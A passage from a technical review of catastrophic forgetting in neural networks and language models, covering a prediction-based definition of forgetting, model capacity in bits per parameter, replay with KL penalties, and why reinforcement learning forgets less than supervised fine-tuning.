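*Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition of forgetting that doesn't require testing on old tasks. Suppose a learner trains on answers drawn from its own current predictions. Those answers give it no new information, so if its predictions change on average, it must have forgotten something.

To measure this, one records the learner's predictions *q* at time *t* and makes many copies of it. Each copy draws an answer at random from its own predictions, trains on that answer, and repeats this for *k* steps. The inputs, if the learner doesn't model them itself, come from held-out data. Averaging the predictions of all the copies gives *q*\*, and the propensity to forget is

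Γₖ(*t*) = D(*q* ‖ *q*\*)

D is a measure of divergence, for instance the KL divergence in classification. The learner forgets if Γ is above zero.

A coin biased towards heads shows why the average matters. An exact Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every possible bias of the coin and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. If it starts with all biases equally likely and the coin lands heads in eight out of eight tosses, it gives the next toss a 9/10 chance of heads. Another head would raise this to 10/11, and a tail would lower it to 9/11. If the next toss is simulated from the learner's own prediction, the average prediction afterwards is 0.9 × 10/11 + 0.1 × 9/11 = 0.9, the same as before the toss.

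Another model has a single weight *w* and predicts heads with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). It also starts at 90% and takes one gradient step on the usual log loss with a learning rate of 5. Its prediction rises to 93.7% after a head and falls to 9.1% after a tail. The weighted average is 85.2%, so the average prediction of heads has dropped without any real toss. For the next toss, Γ is about 0.01.

Sanati and colleagues prove that Γ is zero for every exact Bayesian learner, at every time and for any number of steps, even if none of its hypotheses is true. The core of the proof is that Bayes' rule divides by the predicted probability of each observation, and averaging over simulated observations multiplies by that same probability, so the two cancel. Approximate Bayesian methods lack this guarantee and can forget. The only other update rule the researchers found with a Γ of zero ignores all new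 data.

A learner with a Γ of zero can still score badly on old tasks. Suppose a Bayesian learner assumes that a coin's bias never changes, and sees 100 heads followed by 1,000 tails. It then predicts heads with a probability of about 9%, so it would fail a test on the first hundred tosses. By this definition it has forgotten nothing, because it gave every toss its due weight. It would fail the test because its assumption about the coin was wrong.

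Networks trained by gradient descent forgot in all the settings that Sanati and colleagues tried, including regression, classification and data generation with a fixed source of data. This fits the coin example, where the drift comes from the training rule and would occur even if the task never changed. When the task did change in the experiments, Γ rose sharply at the switch.

They also compared forgetting with training speed, measured by the area under the loss curve (a smaller area means faster training). When they varied the network's size or the momentum (how much each step continues in the direction of earlier ones), the networks that trained fastest forgot an intermediate amount. With too little forgetting, the network adapted slowly, and with too much, training became unstable.

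These experiments were tiny. The regression task had 40 data points, and its standard network had five parameters. The classification task had 100 points and a network with ten hidden units. In a larger test on the CIFAR-10 photographs, convolutional and residual networks forgot more than simpler networks but classified images better.

It's unclear whether the forgetting itself helped. Momentum also affects training speed in other ways, and larger batches of data reduced forgetting while making training faster. The fastest learners in these tests were not the ones that forgot least, but this doesn't show that forgetting made them fast.

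### Three hard cases

Suppose a regulator bans the products a classifier has learned to label "permitted" and permits those it has learned to label "banned". After retraining, accuracy on the old labels drops to zero, which is a total loss as measured by backward transfer. A probe would probably still separate the two groups of products as well as before. The engineers want a high forgetting score here, so accuracy on the old labels is the wrong measure.

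Sanati and colleagues distinguish such cases by the reason for the change. They count swapping the output labels of a trained classifier as forgetting, because no evidence prompted the swap, but not a Bayesian learner's revision of its estimate after a surprising observation. However, Γ can't divide the classifier's actual change into a justified part and a loss, because it measures what the training rule does with the network's own predictions and doesn't use the regulator's new labels.

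A model can also keep a skill but answer in the wrong format. Harmon and colleagues describe coding models that answer a question about a US president and then continue with code, often with further answers inside it, so that a scoring program can't easily extract the intended answer. A few worked examples in the prompt reduce the problem, which suggests that much of the knowledge is still there. If we measured only accuracy, we would count the fact as lost. The model's ability to follow instructions has weakened, though, and that is a loss to anyone whose software depends on the format. Sanati and colleagues' definition covers only information that affects a learner's predictions, so it excludes a fact that never influences any output, even if a probe can find it.

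The last case is a fact that nobody will ask for again. Huang and colleagues note that facts expire at different rates, with a country's interest rate going out of date much sooner than its population figure. If a model overwrites an old interest rate, its accuracy falls only if the old test still includes that question. A relearning test might show that the figure is gone, and by that standard the model has forgotten it. Γ gives no weight to questions missing from the inputs used to compute it, and a definition based on usefulness for future predictions wouldn't count the loss. Any definition that compares predictions has to specify the questions, and that choice can determine whether the model counts as having forgotten.

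### Loss of plasticity, unlearning and model collapse

*Utility-based Perturbed Gradient Descent* (Elsayed and Mahmood, 2023) defines plasticity as the ability to change the function a network computes. It distinguishes plasticity from capacity, the range of functions the network could represent, because a network can lose plasticity without changing size. To isolate loss of plasticity, the paper recommends a series of tasks with little in common, such as recognising digits whose pixels are scrambled differently for each task. Earlier learning is of little use on later tasks, so forgetting it has little effect on later scores, and a decline in those scores points to a loss of plasticity.

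In other settings, forgetting is hard to separate from loss of plasticity. A network may relearn an old task slowly because it has forgotten the task or because it now learns everything slowly, so relearning time measures both. Resetting some weights can restore plasticity but may also erase what the network learned earlier.

Machine unlearning is the deliberate removal of chosen information. *Selective Forgetting* (2026) lists it alongside catastrophic forgetting, which is unintended. One way to unlearn a fact, according to *Deep Research* (2025), is to fine-tune a language model on generated statements that contradict it. The difference between lost information and lost access matters here because recovery after a little retraining helps an engineer who wants to keep an old skill, but means that the deletion failed if the aim was to remove someone's private data.

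Model collapse is the decay of generative models over successive rounds of training on synthetic data. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe the data for round *t* as a mixture:

training data = (1 − λₜ) × human data + λₜ × the current model's output

If λₜ is large, each round starts from data in which rare patterns are already scarcer, and the outputs become less and less varied. Xie and Hu contrast this collapse with catastrophic forgetting, in which interference between tasks causes the damage. They also treat forgetting as mainly a problem for classifiers, which is too narrow given how much language models forget. However, including enough human data in each round helps to prevent collapse, and this remedy resembles replay.

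Sanati and colleagues count model collapse as forgetting by definition, since the model trains on its own output and its predictions change. They call this explanation tautological, and it doesn't predict how fast a model will decay. Whether collapse counts as forgetting also depends on which predictions one compares. Xie and Hu report that a language model trained in a loop without any human data ends up producing a single outcome, and that each outcome's chance of being the one that survives equals its original probability. Every run therefore loses nearly all its variety, yet the average prediction for the next output, taken over many runs, is the same as at the start. A version of Γ that compared only these average next-output predictions would be zero. The formal definition compares whole sequences of future outputs, so Γ is above zero, because the original model produces varied sequences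 while each collapsed model repeats itself.

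## Whether forgetting comes from a lack of capacity

The standard argument that forgetting doesn't come from a lack of capacity compares sequential with joint training. If a network can learn both the old task and the new one in joint training, then some setting of its weights solves both, so it has enough capacity for them. Van de Ven and colleagues draw this conclusion in their 2024 review. The digit experiments fit it, since a network that recognised 98% of the images after joint training recognised only 20% after sequential training.

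The argument proves that a joint solution exists, but not how easily gradient descent can reach it from the weights the first task left behind. A larger network might make this easier. The argument also doesn't apply to a network that fails at joint training. In the earlier model with two weights, only (0,2) solves both task A (input (1,1), target 2) and task B (input (1,0), target 0). These weights don't solve a third task with input (0,1) and target 1, so changing the learning rate or the order of the data can't produce a solution to all three. Joint training ends at (1/3, 4/3), where every answer is off by 1/3. Any weights that solve two of the tasks perfectly leave an error of 1 on the remaining one.

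### How many bits a network can hold

Researchers measure capacity in bits per parameter, where a parameter is any number that training adjusts, such as a weight. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on invented biographies. They chose each person's birth date, university, employer and other details at random, so they could calculate how many bits it takes to record them. They then calculated the minimum number of bits a model must have stored, based on how well it had learned the details. The minimum was about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

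Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. They calculated

bits memorised = bits in the dataset − bits needed to encode it using the model's predictions

For example, a token drawn at random from 1,024 possibilities carries 10 bits. If the trained model gives the correct token a probability of 1/4, encoding it takes only 2 bits, so the model has memorised the other 8. As the dataset grew, the total memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8.

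*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two estimates into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. This range is a rough guide, because the number of bits per parameter depends on the model and the data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.8 bits per parameter when its transformers memorised random labels.

A model can learn from far more text than it can memorise. When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. With more text than that, they retained less about individual passages and learned more of the patterns that many passages share.

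### English and Spanish in a small model

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, tested what happens when a language model has little capacity left. They used a transformer with 6 million parameters, which can hold 1.5 to 3 megabytes at 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Its pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, covered 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 per parameter. A common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation is 20 tokens per parameter. But to get good models that are cheap to run, developers train small ones for much longer, in some cases on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter.

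The researchers first tried joint training on English and Spanish in various proportions. No mixture gave a low loss on both languages, so the joint-training argument doesn't apply to this model.

They then fine-tuned models on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on the kind of text they had learned before. A model pretrained on only 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, and the strength of the penalty determined the tradeoff between the two.

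This comparison is limited because the lightly trained model had learned less English and so had less to forget. Marek and colleagues therefore also compared models of different sizes that had reached the same loss in pretraining, and the larger ones forgot less. Every model reached a target loss on Spanish with a weak penalty, but forgot a lot of English. When the penalty was strong, the small or heavily trained models failed to reach that loss within 100 passes through the data.

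Marek and colleagues conclude that a nearly full model can't store new information without overwriting some of the old. They inferred how full the models were from the models' size and pretraining, rather than measuring the stored bits. Long training could also make a model forget more for other reasons.

They separate spare capacity from two other factors, the learning rate and a training signal that protects the model's old behaviour.

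### Replaying text that the model generates

The protective signal is a form of replay. Marek and colleagues freeze a copy of the model before fine-tuning and add a second term to the loss:

total loss = loss on the new data + λ × KL(old model ‖ new model)

The divergence measures how much the two models' predictions differ on replayed text, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The original training data are often secret or too large to keep, but a language model can generate similar text itself. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) cites LAMOL, a 2020 method that prompted a model with special tokens to generate its own replay data.

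With such data, the penalty is closely related to the ordinary training loss. Fine-tuning changes only the term of the divergence that depends on the new model. This term is the average of −log new(*x*) over texts *x* that the old model generates, where new(*x*) is the probability the new model gives to *x*, so it equals the usual loss on those texts. In practice, comparing the two models' full distributions at each position works somewhat better, because training on a single sampled token makes the gradients noisier.

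Marek and colleagues first tried this on a transformer with 2 million parameters, which learned four tasks on three-digit numbers in this order: addition, reversing the digits, sorting the digits, and addition modulo 1,000, which keeps only the last three digits of a sum. Under ordinary sequential training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed. In the other run, the researchers froze a copy of the model before each new task and had it generate examples of the earlier tasks, instead of storing old examples. Training on the generated examples alongside the new task eliminated the forgetting, so the model evidently had room for all four tasks.

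They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model with about a billion parameters, on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. To produce replay text, they gave the model only the marker that opens a document, and it generated the kind of text found in pretraining data, such as the start of a medical article, an essay on Cinderella and Python code. Ordinary fine-tuning improved the model's Verilog but lowered its average score on three tests of science and general knowledge. The KL penalty prevented almost all of this drop, and it worked equally well on the generated text and on the public pretraining data of another model, OLMo 3. Training on the OLMo 3 data with the usual loss instead of the KL penalty caused more forgetting than using no replay, probably because the model also had to learn an unfamiliar collection of text.

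All three tests were multiple-choice, which can hide much of the damage. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) taught new facts to three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning barely changed the models' scores on a multiple-choice test, but lowered their scores by an average of 35 points on four tests that require written answers. The new facts came with short answers, and the models began to answer everything briefly. When asked for a letter to a friend all in lower case, one model wrote a single sentence that began with a capital letter.

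Shi and colleagues then compared kinds of replay. The table shows averages over the three models and two subjects, in percentage points.

| Text replayed during fine-tuning | Drop in following instructions | Average drop on five tests | Gain on the new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 28.1 | 15.2 |
| Text generated without a prompt | 14.2 | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| The model's own answers to general instructions | about 3 | 2.4 | 15.5 |

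The middle row uses Marek and colleagues' way of sampling unprompted text, but not the rest of their method. This text protected the models less well because chat models mostly answer requests, and the penalty acts directly only on the kind of text it covers. The last column shows that the models learned about as many new facts with replay as without it, so they had room for the facts and lost their other abilities for some reason other than a lack of capacity.

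### The learning rate

To isolate the effect of the learning rate, Marek and colleagues pretrained 6-million-parameter models to the same loss on English and fine-tuned them to the same loss on Spanish. Models forgot less with a low learning rate in fine-tuning or a high one in pretraining. But halving an already low fine-tuning rate doubled the number of steps without further reducing forgetting. Replay avoided much of this slowdown by allowing a high learning rate with little forgetting.

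Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found the same effect of the fine-tuning learning rate in four billion-parameter language models. Among copies of a model with the same loss on the new data, those fine-tuned at higher learning rates did worse on general tests. Capacity can't explain this difference, because the copies were the same size and had learned the new data equally well.

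Rofin and colleagues traced the effect to what happens within a single step. As they lengthened a step, the change in the model's internal features grew roughly in proportion, but the improvement on the new data grew more slowly. A model that takes large steps therefore changes its features more for the same improvement.

### Does a larger network forget less?

Larger networks often forget less, but size alone isn't always enough. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, pretrained image networks on about 14 million photographs and then trained them on two CIFAR-10 tasks of five classes each. A transformer with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% in accuracy on the first task, while one with 86.7 million lost less than 0.5%. Without pretraining, larger networks forgot about as much as smaller ones. Pretraining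 also reduced the overlap between the networks' representations of different classes, and larger networks had less overlap than smaller ones only if they were pretrained.

*Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) reports that width strongly affects forgetting. Ramasesh and colleagues varied the depth of the networks they trained without pretraining, which may explain why the larger ones didn't forget less.

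Even the large pretrained networks forgot some of their pretraining. After training on photographs of house numbers, the largest transformer fell from 48% to 30% accuracy on the original categories, and the smallest fell from 27% to less than 1%. Recognising ten digits is very unlikely to have taken up enough capacity to explain these losses.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, explain how size can matter even when a smaller network could represent the task. In their simplified model, a network of width *N* has room for *N* features, and the lowest total loss comes from keeping those with the highest utility:

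utility of a feature = frequency of its task × the feature's contribution to that task

Suppose one task makes up 90% of the data and another 10%, and each has two features that contribute 1 and 0.25. Multiplying each contribution by the task's share of the data gives utilities of 0.9 and 0.225 for the common task, and 0.1 and 0.025 for the rare one. A network of width two learns only the common task's features, although it could learn the rare task perfectly if it trained on that alone. A network of width three also learns the rare task's main feature.

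Huang and colleagues then withheld a rare task for 1,280 steps at a time. Narrow networks learned a little of it each time it returned, but forgot it before it returned again. Wide networks kept what they had learned and built on it. They had room to learn the common tasks almost completely, so the gradients for those tasks became too small to overwrite the rare one. Language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters showed a similar pattern. A shortage of capacity can therefore cause forgetting indirectly, by leaving errors on common tasks that keep producing large gradients.

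Forgetting a task does not necessarily free the capacity it used. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained small image networks on randomly labelled pictures, then mostly on correctly labelled ones. The networks lost much of what they had learned about the random labels, but ended up less accurate than networks of the same size that had started with correct labels. The difference almost vanished in large networks.

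Harwani and Zheng report a similar effect in language models with up to a billion parameters, which learned English less well if they had started with code, mathematics or another language. This evidence is weaker because the models that started with English were trained on more than twice as much English in total. The largest model was also trained on only about 1.4 bytes of text per parameter, so it probably did not lack capacity.

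### Long pretraining

If pretraining gradually fills a model, longer pretraining should make it harder to fine-tune without loss. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports such an effect in copies of OLMo-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, saved at different stages of pretraining. Later copies were better before fine-tuning, but after training to follow instructions, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored 2% to 3% lower on several tests than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. The effect didn't appear in a model with 7 billion parameters pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model, so the difference fits an explanation based on capacity.

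But Springer and colleagues propose another cause of forgetting, which they call progressive sensitivity. They trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters for different lengths of time and then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer. Noise contains nothing for the model to learn, so the damage can't have come from new information displacing old information.

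They explain this with a two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. If noise of size γ hits the weights after training, then learning feature *n* changes the final loss by at least

(2*d*γ² − σₙ) σₙ

Here σₙ is the feature's strength and *d* is the network's width. Learning the feature lowers the loss by σₙ², but noise can then damage the feature, which adds 2*d*γ²σₙ to the loss. Once the remaining features are weaker than 2*d*γ², learning them raises the loss overall. Capacity and sensitivity may still be related in real models, because a full model has few unused weights that noise could change harmlessly.

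Rofin and colleagues argue that sensitivity grows because sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction, increases. Sharpness rises as developers lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) supports this explanation. In its experiments, models trained with a method that seeks flatter regions of the loss did no better in pretraining than ordinary models of the same size, but forgot less for a given amount of new learning. The final learning rate can't be the whole explanation, however, because Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in all their small models and sensitivity still grew with the length of pretraining.

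Ramasesh and colleagues found in 2022 that longer pretraining reduced forgetting. The two results can both hold because Ramasesh and colleagues measured how well image networks kept the first task they learned after pretraining, while Springer and colleagues measured the loss of abilities learned during pretraining.

### From small models to large ones

Most of Marek and colleagues' experiments used models with up to 46 million parameters and a single new task. They also tested replay in a larger Llama model, but not whether a model of that size runs out of capacity. Every finite model has a capacity limit, but it is still unclear how often large models come close to it.

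A rough calculation suggests that ordinary fine-tuning seldom needs much capacity. Shi and colleagues taught each model 9,600 answers of about 30 tokens each, or some 290,000 tokens in total. Even at 17 bits per token, enough to distinguish 131,072 different tokens, the answers take up about 5 million bits. A model with 3 billion parameters holds 6 billion bits if each parameter stores 2 bits. If that model were already full, it would need to displace less than 0.1% of its contents to store the answers, yet ordinary fine-tuning lowered the test scores by 28 points on average.

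Capacity is more likely to matter in small models with very long pretraining, or when new data keep arriving. *On Understanding of the Dynamics of Model Capacity in Continual Learning* (2025) trained language models with 8 million and 134 million parameters on a series of datasets. Its measure of the loss from forgetting tended to rise as datasets were added, even with replay, though it stayed lower in the larger model. Developers can enlarge the model or remove less useful weights (pruning) to free capacity. They can also accept some forgetting, which may make the best use of limited memory.

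## Why some kinds of fine-tuning forget less than others

How much fine-tuning damages a model's other abilities depends partly on where the training answers come from. Developers mostly fine-tune a language model by training it to copy given answers or by rewarding successful answers that it generates itself.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy example answers. Each example pairs a prompt with an answer written by a person or another model, and the loss is the negative log of the probability the model assigns to that answer. Training raises this probability, however unlikely the model was to give that answer before.

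In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. A common algorithm called GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and compares each score, or reward, with the group's average. In its simplest form, each answer contributes

change in the weights = learning rate × (reward − average reward) × gradient of log(probability of the answer)

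Suppose two of eight answers are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25, so the correct answers are weighted by 0.75 and the wrong ones by −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every weight is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model trains on outputs it has just produced. This is called on-policy training, where the "policy" is the rule for choosing outputs, here the model itself. Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of answers is off-policy.

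### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter chat model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot controller, to pick up a can. For supervised fine-tuning, DeepSeek R1 wrote the mathematics answers and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers. Reinforcement learning used only a reward for success, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. To measure forgetting, they tested the chat model on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

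Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning can both cause little forgetting when the model learns little of the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best old-task scores at each level of new-task accuracy. As new-task accuracy rose, old-task scores stayed almost flat under reinforcement learning but fell under supervised fine-tuning. The drop was steepest in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses on the old ones. Versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same tradeoff when trained on the chemistry questions with supervised fine-tuning.

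To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers ran a smaller experiment. They trained a network on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing, then trained it further on digits alone. In this second stage, the network had to label each digit with a number from 0 to 9, and any label of the right parity counted as correct. An image of a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, so many different labellings were perfectly accurate. One supervised dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while reinforcement learning rewarded any label of the right parity.

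Both methods fell on a single curve when forgetting on the clothing task was plotted against KL(original model ‖ fine-tuned model), measured on the digits. That curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The KL divergence in the other direction accounted for 93%, while measures of how far the weights or the internal activity had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, the same kind of curve accounted for 71%.

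To test whether the KL divergence matters in itself or only correlates with forgetting, the researchers also changed the labels. For each digit image, they calculated the correct labelling closest to the original model's predictions. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning. The choice of answers therefore seems to matter more than the training algorithm.

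Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers and also pushes it away from wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two differences separately on the chemistry questions and found that only training on the model's own answers mattered. An on-policy method that ignored wrong answers behaved like GRPO, while an off-policy method that used wrong answers from another model behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

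### The closest correct solution

A small example shows why training a model on its own answers keeps it close to where it started. Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time, B 20% and C 20%, and both A and B are correct. Each row of the table describes a new model that always answers correctly.

| New model | A | B | C | KL(new ‖ original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops C and keeps the ratio of A to B | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0.22 |
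| Always answers A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.51 |
| Always answers B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.61 |

If whoever wrote a supervised dataset happens to prefer B, training leads to the last row. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that discarding wrong answers and rescaling the rest, as in the first row, always gives the perfectly accurate distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the original. A step of reinforcement learning moves the model towards the distribution this procedure would give for the current model. Under idealised assumptions, repeated steps end at the closest correct solution the model can represent. Shenfeld and colleagues call this tendency towards close solutions "RL's Razor".

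Neural networks do not generally satisfy those assumptions, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified model that picks a strategy and then an answer. They note that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty eventually leaves this model using only the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. This corresponds to the second row, which is further from the original than the first but much closer than the third.

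The proof also concerns KL(new ‖ original), but the best predictor of forgetting was KL(original ‖ new). Nor does the proof explain why changing a model's answers about digits should damage its answers about clothing, a question Shenfeld and colleagues leave open.

### What the target includes

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The new tasks were instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles. Removing the usual KL penalty made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following, so the penalty is not the main reason for the advantage.

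The result surprised them because of what the two methods minimise. Supervised fine-tuning minimises KL(target ‖ model), the forward KL, where the target is the distribution of the given answers. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β minimises KL(model ‖ target), the reverse KL, with the target

target probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(reward/β)

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the forward KL is an average over samples from the target, while the reverse KL is an average over samples from the model. The forward KL is large if the model misses outputs that the target often produces. The reverse KL is large if the model produces outputs that the target rarely produces, but it can stay fairly small when the model covers only one cluster of the target's likely outputs, called a mode. One might therefore expect reinforcement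 learning to lose old behaviour more readily.

Chen and colleagues tested this with bell curves, using one peak to represent old behaviour and another to represent new behaviour. When the model had only one peak, the forward KL caused less forgetting, as expected. By the time the model's overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, its overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.64 under the forward KL and 0.70 under the reverse KL. When the model had two peaks, the reverse KL caused less forgetting. It moved the spare peak to the new position and left the old one largely intact, while the forward KL reduced the old overlap by 0.12. They argue that a large language model is more like the two-peak model because it has many kinds of behaviour.

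Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned this picture into a theory. Their model produces old behaviour with probability β (here a weight, not the penalty strength) and new behaviour with probability 1 − β. Suppose that it already has the exact form of both and that the two never overlap, so that only β remains to be learned. Fitting the new data alone then gives

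KL(new data ‖ model) = log[1/(1 − β)]

This is smallest at β = 0. Probabilities add up to one, so anything the model spends on old behaviour is missing from the new data's likelihood. If the target instead contains a share α of old behaviour, the reverse KL is

KL(model ‖ target) = β log(β/α) + (1 − β) log[(1 − β)/(1 − α)]

This is smallest at β = α. The table gives both values for a target with equal shares.

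| Weight of old behaviour, β | Forward KL, new data only | Reverse KL, half of the target old |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

The two columns differ in both their targets and the direction of the divergence, and the old behaviour survives here because of the target. The forward KL to the mixed target is also smallest at β = α, and the reverse KL to a target with no old behaviour would be infinite for any β above zero. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan make a related point about replay, which is that the best β is λ if a fraction λ of the supervised data is old.

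Replay has a different function in the reverse-KL case, where the target already includes the old behaviour. If the model produces old behaviour 1% of the time, a batch of 64 samples has a 53% chance of containing none of it, and the model then trains as if only the new behaviour existed. Replay makes such batches rare without changing the best solution.

When the old and new behaviours overlap, minimizing the reverse KL can also distort the form of the old one. This distortion shrinks exponentially with the squared distance between them.

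Old and new behaviour are usually responses to different prompts, but the theory treats them as alternative outputs of one distribution. A model trained on mathematics questions samples no answers about history, and its reinforcement-learning target only includes the original model's way of answering mathematics questions. Experiments are needed to find out whether this also protects its knowledge of history.

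### Distance on the new task and on the old ones

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that the KL divergence should be measured on the old tasks. They prove that

drop in the average reward on an old task ≤ B × √(H × D/2)

B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average KL(old model ‖ new model) per token on the old task. For answers of up to 100 tokens with rewards between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.0002 per token limits the drop to at most 0.1. Divergence measured on the new task doesn't guarantee such a limit unless the two tasks are similar.

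However, a model's outputs can diverge far from the original's without the model losing much ability, since it can switch between equally good answers. This may explain a result that seems to contradict Shenfeld and colleagues. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, using reinforcement learning for one model and supervised fine-tuning for another. The reinforcement-learned model kept more of its old abilities, although its outputs had moved further from the original model's in KL divergence.

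They looked for an explanation in the model's attention heads, which move information between tokens. In the original model, they identified a circuit of 297 heads that together produced its answers to chemistry questions. About 68% of these heads remained in the circuit after reinforcement learning, compared with 52% after supervised fine-tuning.

The study is weak evidence against RL's Razor. It defines the divergence on the old tasks and reports no values for it, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new task. Reinforcement learning also started from the supervised model, so the final model's distance from the original includes the change from supervised training. The study identified the circuit using the chemistry questions from fine-tuning, so the circuit's survival doesn't directly show that the model kept its circuits for other tasks.

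### When reinforcement learning forgets

Luo and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning prevents forgetting over a series of tasks. They suspected that earlier studies had used old datasets that the models might have seen in pretraining. So they chose five image-and-text datasets from 2025, covering medical images, navigation, geometry, puzzles and financial charts, and trained Qwen3-VL-4B on them one after another. GSPO is a variant of GRPO. The last column averages eleven tests of general ability, on which the original model scored 59.5%.

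| Training method | Average right after each task | Average after all five | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 53.1% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on the current task | 58.7% | 52.2% | – |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 50.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | 64.3% |

Reinforcement learning clearly caused forgetting, but less than supervised fine-tuning did. The average loss was 11 points with GRPO and 14 with GSPO, compared with 22 with supervised fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty on the current task limits learning without reliably improving retention across the model sizes they tried. For this model, though, the penalty reduced new learning by less than one point and raised the final average by almost four.

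CPO, the researchers' own method, penalises changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. This is a substitute for measuring the divergence on old data, and it takes less compute. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights had almost no effect.

Cheng and colleagues use a simplified model to explain how reinforcement learning can both improve and damage abilities outside its training data. Training on one subject makes the strategies that work there more likely wherever the prompts look similar. Suppose a network uses three strategies with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and training favours the first two. Their probabilities rise to 62.5% and 37.5%, and the third falls to zero. The network then gets better at other tasks with similar prompts that need the first strategy, but can no longer solve those that need the third. Supervised fine-tuning is riskier in the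 simplified model because it reinforces only the strategies in the demonstrations and can suppress other valid ones.

The experiments partly fit this account. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, Qwen3-14B used an average of 2.66 different strategies over repeated attempts at a question, down from 3.24. Yet 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that had not appeared in sixteen attempts by the original model, so training did more than narrow the choice among common strategies. Training on the same mathematics problems changed Qwen and Gemma models' scores in opposite directions on many other tests. Supervised fine-tuning generally caused broader forgetting than reinforcement learning, although the supervised Qwen model beat the ones trained with reinforcement learning on a set of hard science questions.

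### A model as its own teacher

Reinforcement learning is slow because a whole answer may yield only one score. Distillation gives more detailed feedback because a teacher model supplies probabilities for the next token at each point in the text. In on-policy distillation, the teacher supplies these probabilities for text the student writes. In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student with extra information in its prompt, such as a worked solution.

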